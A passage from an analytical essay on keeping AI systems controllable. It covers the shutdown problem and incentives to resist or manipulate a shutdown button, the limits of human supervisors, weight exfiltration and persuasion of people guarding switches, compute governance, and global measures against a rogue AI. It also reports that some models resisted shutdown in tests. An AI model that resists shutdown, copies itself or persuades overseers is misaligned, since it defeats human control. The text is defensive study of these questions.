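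They test that aim on a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers give it one reward for its normal work and another for shutting down when somebody presses the button. The difficulty is setting the size of the shutdown reward. To illustrate the proof's reasoning with invented figures, suppose normal work is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can give up 5 of the 100 to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

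| Reward for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent will use resources to keep people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent will use resources to get itself shut down, and might do something alarming on purpose so that its programmers press the button. The agent does best by leaving the button alone only when the reward for being shut down equals the reward for continuing to run.

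Matching the shutdown reward to the value of continuing is fragile, because the reward has to change whenever the agent finds a better plan. An agent that is indifferent about the button also has no reason to maintain it. If the button breaks, repairing it lowers the agent's score whenever the repair takes time or resources away from its task. The third requirement therefore fails even when the first is met.

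In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) try to make use of the high reward for shutdown by proposing systems whose final goal is to be shut down. If such a system learns how to escape human control, it will turn itself off instead of harming people, so its shutdown works as a tripwire that reveals a dangerous capability. They argue that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is not so serious, since a system that can reach its own button will press it. This is convincing for a system with access to the button. But to get any work out of the system, its developer has to keep the button out of reach until the work is done, and the incentive to manipulate people remains during that time.

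### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise a numerical score, and Thornley proves similar results for a wider class of agents. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Here, words like "prefer" describe only patterns in the agent's choices, not feelings.

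His First Theorem shows how an agent's preferences about being shut down can lead it to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the chance that somebody presses the button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 90% if it tries to bring it about. An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press, because this makes the outcome it prefers more likely. An agent that prefers to be shut down will try to get the button pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent plans ahead, has consistent preferences, and doesn't care about tampering in itself.

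Roughly stated, the Second Theorem is that agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often prefer either that the shutdown button be pressed or that it not be pressed. The Third Theorem is that patient agents will give up something now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents, which developers need for long projects, will give up more. Suppose that interfering today raises the chance of a result worth 100 units, ten steps from now, by 40 percentage points. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a step would give up to about 14 units today for this, while one that discounts by 1% would give up to about 36.

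The theorems show that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. They do not prove that a solution is impossible. In a preliminary review, Thornley found no condition for which it was clear both that a useful agent could learn to violate it and that violating it would help.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that the action is bad. In the earlier example, where the action is good with probability 0.95, if people ask for shutdown in 90% of the bad cases and 9% of the good ones, a request lowers that probability to about 0.66. Acting is then worth about −0.3, so an agent that serves people's interests stops. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to prefer a history in which it honours a request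 to one in which it defies the request, which violates Thornley's assumption that tampering as such does not matter.

This reply depends on how confident the agent was before the request. If it thought the action was good with probability 0.99, the same request lowers that probability only to 0.91. Acting is still worth about 7.2, so the agent carries on. Thorstad would answer that people can express how alarmed they are, and that an agent would have to be badly confused or largely indifferent to human welfare to risk extinction after an emphatic warning. He says Thornley shows only that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want.

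That is a fair criticism of using the theorems to predict extinction. But complete control also requires preventing much smaller harms. An agent that would stop before causing human extinction might still refuse to stop before deleting a company's archive if it judged that its user really wanted the deletion.

A separate argument that AI would resist shutdown starts from training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, as Thorstad recounts, assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have earned a perfect score in training. For every goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, one can construct others that favour some way of continuing, and the more ways there are to continue, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never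 seen one, and current models also apply lessons from training to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to related theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that how an agent would behave under most possible variants of its goals reveals little about how it will act.

These objections weaken the claim that AI systems resist shutdown by default, but they don't give developers a way to prevent resistance. In tests, some current models have resisted shutdown in some situations, though Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to establish how future systems would behave when a catastrophe was at stake.

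### Agents without a preference about how long they run

Thornley's own remedy, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents that have no preference about when they stop. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions until the agent shuts down. A POST agent prefers a good five-hour run to a bad five-hour run, but has no preference between any five-hour run and any two-hour run.

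Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two runs will choose the longer one if its reward increases even slightly, so Soares and colleagues had to match the two rewards exactly. Thornley wants an agent that still has no preference after such an increase. In the same way, a hiker may be unable to rank a week in the mountains against a week at the sea, even if one of them becomes a dollar cheaper. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly proposes that a system's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

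According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions never sacrifices anything to change the probabilities of different run lengths. Blocking a shutdown button usually takes at least some effort, so the agent would not do it.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and four colleagues trained agents towards this in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes. An agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The reward scheme encourages it to vary the length of its runs, and to collect as many coins as possible for whatever length results. The researchers measure how evenly the agent chooses between lengths by

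*neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l),*

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that a run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always picks the longer one scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and coins collected at a given length.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents worse at their work. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The short game yields one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two coins, while the neutral agent extends it only half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it half the time and average 50.5. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure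 of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

If a person should decide how long an agent runs, an agent that makes no effort to extend its run loses nothing its user wanted. The loss is greater when the agent has to survive to do its job. A delivery robot has to avoid traffic, for example, and if it won't sacrifice anything to keep running, it needs another reason to be careful, such as the value of the parcel. Developers would also have to show that the agent won't build a successor that resists shutdown, and that results from maze experiments carry over to systems that understand what a shutdown button is.

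### How well people supervise machines

A system that always accepts an override is safe only if somebody overrides it when necessary. Tao discusses fatal crashes in California and Texas in which Tesla drivers using Autopilot at night did not take over. He concludes that overrides need better design and that users need more education. Research on human supervision suggests that neither will be enough for some tasks.

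Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events on their instruments. All the students could see the same instruments, but some also had a computer aid that usually announced the events. When the aid failed to announce one, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who never had the aid.

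Expertise helps people oversee AI, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
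| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a supervisor matters. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good clinical system would produce, so it does not measure how often patients would be harmed. Rarer errors could make supervision harder, though. Someone who reviews 100 decisions a day from a system that errs once in 10,000 will see a mistake about once every 100 working days.

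The off-switch game shows why this kind of failure is easy to miss. If the action is good with probability 0.95 and the supervisor approves everything, deferring to her is worth 8.5, the same as acting alone. The robot gains nothing by disabling its switch, so it appears perfectly obedient even though she prevents no harm. A supervisor who never blocks a good action but misses 55% of the bad ones raises the value from 8.5 to 8.95, less than half the improvement a perfect supervisor would bring.

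When an automated car hands control back to its driver, the main constraint is time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive an automated car at 70 miles per hour in a simulator and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers with another task were slower and less predictable.

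*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019), an analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and later when they were holding a device such as a phone. After putting their hands on the wheel, drivers must also work out what is happening on the road. A car that may need help within two seconds therefore can't rely on a passenger who is reading, and must be able to reach a safe stop by itself.

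Officials who oversee algorithms usually have more time, and the evidence about them is mixed. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare-benefit decisions had made them alert to such bias.

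There is also direct evidence that staff can catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had their own information to compare with the score, which many people who oversee AI systems lack.

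Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before using an algorithm. Such a test would strengthen Tao's mandates, because AIM 2 requires the option to intervene but not any measurement of how often people use it correctly.

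### Variety and speed

Better training cannot remove every limit on a supervisor. Ashby, whose work on regulators came up in connection with Yampolskiy, also formulated the law of requisite variety, which relates the number of responses a regulator has to the number of disturbances it faces. Suppose that a system can go wrong in 12 ways, that its supervisor has three possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each fault. She then cannot reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than 12 / 3 = 4. In general,

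*number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.*

If only one outcome is acceptable, she needs at least as many responses as there are faults.

An off switch often works against a system that can fail in thousands of ways, although by this count it should be almost useless. The law assumes that different faults lead to different outcomes, but stopping the system can make those outcomes nearly the same. A parked taxi, for example, is in much the same state whichever fault made the passenger stop it. An off switch is therefore a strong control for systems that can stop safely. It is weaker for an aircraft in flight or the software that balances a power grid, where stopping can itself cause a disaster, and it can't recall money that an agent has already sent.

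Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* that people could not control a superintelligence and that it would take power away from its builders instead of giving them more. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Tao's first three mandates cover the last three of these. Tao also wants users to be able to question a decision and learn the reasons for it, but he proposes no mandate for that.

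Aguirre argues that control is adversarial and that people would lose a contest against a faster and more capable opponent. Another of his arguments, based on the gap in speed and complexity, applies even if the system shares people's aims. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he wrote that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people and take in vastly more data. At 200 times human speed, a system could do the equivalent of more than half an hour of human work in the ten seconds a person needs to understand an alarm, and five 40-hour weeks of work during an hour's meeting about whether to intervene.

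Complexity makes human intervention harder. If an AI system's plan has 10,000 interdependent steps, a supervisor has to rely on a summary, and only the system can write one in time. She can still formally reject the plan, but her decision depends on what the summary includes. This is a problem even if the system is honest, because any summary short enough for her to read leaves out most of the plan.

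Speed is easier to deal with than complexity. A rule that holds every irreversible action until a person approves it gives that person as much time as they need, however fast the system calculates, and machines that handle physical goods such as steel or medicine are limited by the speed of physical processes. However, competitors may refuse to accept the delay that approval causes. Waiting does not make a complex plan understandable. Sometimes a simple check is enough, as with a mathematical proof whose steps a short program can verify, but nobody has such a check for a plan whose effects depend on how millions of people react. Aguirre is therefore more persuasive about understanding and overriding a superintelligence's decisions than about shutting it down. People can shut it down without following its reasoning, as long as they control the switch and recognise the need to use it.

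### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

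For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check helps less if both people see the same confident output. If each independently misses 55% of wrong matches, together they miss about 30%, but if the output misleads both about the same matches, they still miss 55%.

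These duties were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

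Jane's taxi would mostly fall outside Article 14 even then, because the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation. The article covers an agent that writes software or manages a payment account only if somebody uses it for a high-risk purpose, however powerful its underlying general-purpose model is. Where the article applies, the system must be designed so that people can intervene, and another article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum for how many of the system's errors the overseers must catch.

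## Control of chips, power and physical equipment

An off switch is only useful if the system it controls cannot disable it. Tao argues that people can always keep such a switch, even for an AI system far more intelligent than they are. His argument has four premises:

1. An AI system is software and can do nothing without chips and electricity.
2. People own the chips and control the electricity.
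3. Software can act on the physical world only through equipment that has digital controls.
4. Fitting digital controls to equipment is itself physical work, so people have to do it first.

A switch that can only be moved by hand stays out of an AI system's reach, because the system has no body of its own and cannot wire the switch up. Tao calls this lack of a body AI's "Achilles' heel". He suggests guarding the most important switches with devices that detect tampering and destroy themselves to stop it.

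For a generative model, Tao's third mandate requires humans to authorise the power that runs the chips. Most users don't host large models, so he gives this duty to developers and compute centres. He concedes that switching off a model in the cloud may be difficult.

### Copies, published models and digital controls

An AI system needs chips to run, but they don't have to be the ones it is running on now. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each takes up one terabyte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it to another data centre in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If an operator cuts the power after half an hour, there may already be a copy elsewhere that the shutdown doesn't affect.

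Slowing the connection helps, since the same copy takes more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. That speed still carries about 1.25 million characters of text a second, enough for several thousand simultaneous chats, because answers are tiny compared with the weights. To protect models from attack by other states, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends hardware barriers, including data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND says that operators could build such centres today with proven technologies.

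The second premise treats people as a single owner. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can run it on their own machine, and the developer cannot turn off those copies. Power companies don't control every data centre's supply either. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* distinguishes sites that draw on the public grid from those with generation behind the meter or off the grid. The owner's staff can still turn off a site that generates its own power, but the owner may not want them to.

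The third premise offers less protection than it seems, because much of the equipment that matters already has digital controls. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, the agents control robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The scenario is invented, but utilities do run pumps and power stations by computer.

Even a hand-operated switch depends on digital information if its operator relies on a screen to know when to use it. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The operators could have stopped the machines but saw no reason to. A manual switch therefore also needs some instruments that no computer can alter, such as a mechanical pressure gauge.

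Robots weaken the fourth premise, since a robot with hands can move a manual switch. Tao would apply his first three mandates to household robots as well, so that another AI system could not recruit them. But the switch would then depend on the software in every robot that could reach it, and it was made manual to avoid depending on software. Keeping the switch in a locked room without robots is a better safeguard.

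The argument works well for a particular machine if its operator controls its connections, power supply and surroundings. It doesn't show that people can switch off every copy of a system, or that nobody would move the switch on the system's behalf.

### Persuading the people at the switch

To deter people from helping AI, the severe penalties Tao proposes would have to outweigh whatever a system could say to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current models are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

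In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI model or a person arguing for that position, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI model or a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

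| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

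The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

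The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But even a brief effect could be enough to get someone to disable an off switch, because doing so may take only a minute.

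Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from breaking a security rule and risking prison. The results on attitudes are a poor guide to such behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. So nobody can calculate from these experiments how often a technician would give in to persuasion.

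A switch is easier to protect if few people can reach it. Suppose one person in 10,000 would help a system disable a safeguard after talking to it. A chatbot with a million users could find about 100 helpers. If only 12 people can enter the switch room, the chance that any of them would help is about 0.12%, assuming they are no easier to persuade than other users. The operator can reduce this chance further by requiring two people to act together and by limiting the system to short, slow messages to them. Even then, the system might be as persuasive as a trained debater, so it is safer if the people guarding the switch don't talk to it at all.

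### Governing compute

Switches are more useful if governments know where the large AI systems are. Compute governance uses rules and technical controls on chips to influence who can train and run AI systems. It relies on the fact that chips, unlike software, cannot be copied over a network. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and all of them rely on lithography machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML.

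Training a frontier model also takes too many chips to hide easily. The amount of computation is

*operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.*

Compute governance is much better at finding a large training run than at finding a copy of an existing model, because the training run needs far more chips and power. A run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days needs about 29,000 chips, if each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of capacity. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses about 40 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town. A finished model can run on a single server with eight chips.

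**Tracking chips.** The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and records its first buyer in a register. Owners then report every sale, move and loss, and inspectors check a random sample to see whether the chips are at their registered locations. If 2% of the chips at a large site are missing, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Tracking misses chips sold before the register began, unless their owners report them, and smugglers can evade it by buying through shell companies.

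**Reporting training runs.** A developer has to notify a regulator when a run will exceed a set number of operations. Cloud companies can check these reports against their own records of who rented how many chips. A developer might evade the rule by splitting a run among several providers. Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold. If they halve the computation needed each year, after three years a developer can train an equally capable model with an eighth of the operations, and may no longer have to report it.

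**Licensing.** Under licensing, a developer must show evidence of safety before training begins, and the regulator can refuse permission, impose conditions or withdraw permission later. This is the strongest legal tool because it can stop a dangerous system from being built. However, it works only on developers who apply, so the regulator needs tracking and reporting to find those who don't.

**Location checks.** A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

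*d ≤ c · t / 2,*

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 6 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away. A chip can delay its reply to seem more distant, but it cannot seem closer unless someone has copied its key. The check shows where the chip is, not what it is computing.

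**Usage limits in the chip.** A chip could require a signed permit that expires after a few months, and slow down or stop if the permit isn't renewed. Designers could also limit how many chips can work together, which would hinder large training runs but allow smaller uses. The flexible hardware guarantees and memory throttling mentioned earlier are also usage limits.

People who own a chip have plenty of time to attack its limits. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that ran at about half speed when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 outsiders had software that removed it on most of the others. A state trying to unlock AI chips would have more money and more to gain. Permits also create new dangers, because anyone who stole the signing key could approve forbidden uses,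 and anyone who blocked renewals could disable chips that a hospital depends on.

| Mechanism | What it detects or prevents | Main costs | Who has to cooperate | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Missing chips and undeclared large sites | Records and inspections | Chip makers, sellers and owners | No worldwide register; the US requires licences to export advanced chips to some countries |
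| Reporting training runs | Large runs by developers who comply | Paperwork and disclosure of business plans | Developers and cloud companies | The EU requires notice above 10^25 operations; a US federal requirement ended in January 2025 |
| Licensing | Training without approved safeguards | Delay, and an expert regulator | Developers, with courts to enforce refusals | A proposal; neither the EU nor the US federal government licenses training runs |
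| Location checks | Chips in forbidden countries | Trusted servers and secure keys | Chip makers and data-centre operators | Nvidia announced optional monitoring software in December 2025; a US bill introduced that year would require checks on exported chips |
| Usage limits | Forbidden uses of a chip | New hardware, lost performance and the risk of stolen keys | Chip makers and whoever issues permits | Mostly research designs |
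| Emergency shutdown of a site | Further activity at that site | Lost service | The site's operator and its power supplier | Operators can do it; California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a shutdown capability for large models |

All of these measures except the shutdown have to be in place before an emergency. They also depend on cooperation between rival countries, because a developer refused a licence in one country can move to another.

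### What it costs to shut down a site

Cutting the power to a data centre takes more than one switch, because data centres are designed to keep running when the grid supply stops. Batteries take over within moments and generators start. Cloud software may also detect the failure and restart the same work at another site. An operator therefore has to turn off this automatic recovery and block outgoing connections before cutting the main supply, the batteries and the generators.

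Tao proposes that developers pledge to use his two off switches in turn if they suspect a system is out of control, starting with physical actions, and to restart it only after removing the fault. The pledge also requires them to consider whether a new system would remain under control in combination with existing systems, which is a much harder test than examining it alone.

Shutting down a site used only for training is fairly cheap. If the 29,000 chips in the earlier example rent for $2 an hour each, a day without them costs about $1.4 million. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they would lose only the work done since the last copy.

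Shutting down an AI service that hospitals and banks rely on could do more damage than idling the training site. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, including $1.94 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking. The total would cover the cost of keeping the training site idle for more than ten years. CrowdStrike's product was not an AI service, but the case shows how much damage the sudden loss of shared software can do.

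The cost affects how certain officials need to be before they act. Let p be the probability that a system will cause a disaster, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of shutting it down. If a shutdown would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile on average when

*p · H > C.*

Suppose the disaster would do $10 billion of damage. Shutting down the training site for a day is justified if the probability of disaster is above 0.014%. If shutting down the shared service costs $5.4 billion, the probability has to exceed 54%. By the time officials are that certain, it may be too late. Dependence on a system can therefore make its off switch unusable in practice, even if the system never resists.

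The remedy is to make an interruption less costly. If hospitals had paper procedures and banks had a second system with a different model and data centre, a shutdown might cost $500 million instead, and the threshold would fall to 5%. Staff need to practise using these backups regularly, because those who have never worked without the software will not learn how during an emergency. Developers can also run experimental agents at separate sites from those that serve hospitals.

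Security policy often aims to prevent compute from being shut off. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuous access to compute a national security priority because an interruption at a data centre can spread to other critical systems. Concern about hostile interruptions is reasonable, since Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that the strikes cut power delivery and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage.

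An enemy can exploit the same dependence on physical supplies that makes AI controllable. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a research model in which an adversary could put pressure on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff. The easiest way to protect a site from interruption is to remove ways of interrupting it, but this could also stop the site's own operator from shutting it down. Designers can avoid that conflict if they plan for both defense and shutdown.

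### Stopping a system that has spread

Turning off one site is not enough if copies of an AI system are running in many countries. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a system that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better if the targets were known.

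The most drastic proposal is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could be enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may well have shielding of this kind. Each explosion would produce a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

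The pulses could cripple the electricity grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight back, while shielded robots might keep working. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the measure may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to do completely. One method is to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that data should take. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find other routes. Another method is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This may be easier to arrange, because only twelve organisations run these servers and nine have headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would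 keep most names working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. All these methods would harm finance, public safety and other services that need the internet. Even if they worked, they would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate the search.

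The last measure is to use other software against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing time the system needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the system. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, and they would do less damage to infrastructure. A hunter/killer could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing time.

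But these tools are still speculative, and a hunter/killer may need so much independence to defeat the rogue system that people lose control of it too. A built-in off switch for the vermin would give the rogue system something to attack. Using either tool would mean releasing one program that spreads by breaking into computers to stop another, which makes sense only if the rogue system is clearly worse.

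Vermeer judges that none of the three measures is a reliable way to regain control. His analysis is preliminary and assumes an extreme case, in which the system can survive without human maintenance and has spread or will spread worldwide. It therefore doesn't show that smaller escapes are unstoppable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second group, it recommends investing now in resilience that restricts what an AI system could attack.

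Officials would also need to know who was behind an attack. In RAND's exercise, participants playing senior US security officials found this essential to shaping the international response. If a foreign government had launched the agents, diplomacy or threats might stop them, but a government that had lost control of its own agents could need help.

Vermeer recommends agreeing on plans with other countries and companies in advance, so that many local and regional shutdowns could replace a single desperate measure. A plan could specify who may order a site to close, how operators verify the order, and which hospitals need a backup first. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also urge governments to strengthen the protection of model weights. If no copy of the weights has left a data centre, its operator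 can still stop the model by switching off the equipment there.

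## Denying AI systems property, legal status and office

Cutting off an AI system's power or money works only if the system has no other source of them. Suppose an AI agent runs on a rented server that costs $384 a day and earns $500 a day by writing software (the figures are invented). If the earnings go to its user, she can stop the agent by no longer paying for the server. If the agent has its own account, it can pay the bill itself. After 100 days it has saved $11,600, enough to run for another month without income, and it can rent a second server in another country before she notices.

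Tao wants to rule this out with his last three mandates, the rules for society.

### Identity, ownership and office

AIM 4 gives AI systems a class of identity distinct from that of humans. Tao bases this on physical differences, since software can move between chips and multiply, while a person has one body and one life. He mentions Saudi Arabia, which in 2017 granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, though without the legal rights and duties of a human citizen. He calls the mandate self-evident and not yet pressing, but it matters more than that because the other two mandates depend on it. For example, a bank can't refuse an account to an AI system if it can't tell that the customer is one.

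Under AIM 5, an AI system cannot own money, physical property, patents, copyrights or shares. It may use only what a person has authorised. AIM 6 bars AI systems from voting and holding official positions, including those of company officers, who direct resources they do not own. Tao asks how anyone would count the votes of identical copies. In a town with 20,000 voters, whoever could run 20,001 copies would control the council. He accepts that some AI systems might make better mayors than people, but fears that their superiority would lead to AI ruling people completely. He prefers human mayors who use AI.

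AIM 5 governs legal title, but software can control money without having title to it. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, for instance, can spend the money in it, including an AI agent that no court would recognize as the owner. To make the mandate effective, governments would also have to require companies that rent out servers to check who is paying them.

### The law in 2026

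Much of AIM 5 is already law by default. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe how US law treats an AI system as the property of whoever created it. The owner may copy, change or delete it, and the system has no rights or duties of its own, whatever its abilities. Legislatures could change this, since companies, which are not human either, can own property, make contracts and sue. Part of AIM 6 is also in force. In Delaware, where about two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated, every company director must be human.

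The best-known court cases concern Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light that he said his AI system, DABUS, had invented. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another US appeals court ruled against copyright registration for a picture that Thaler said another of his systems had made by itself. The court noted that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only for human authors, such as the rule that ties the length of a copyright to the author's lifetime.

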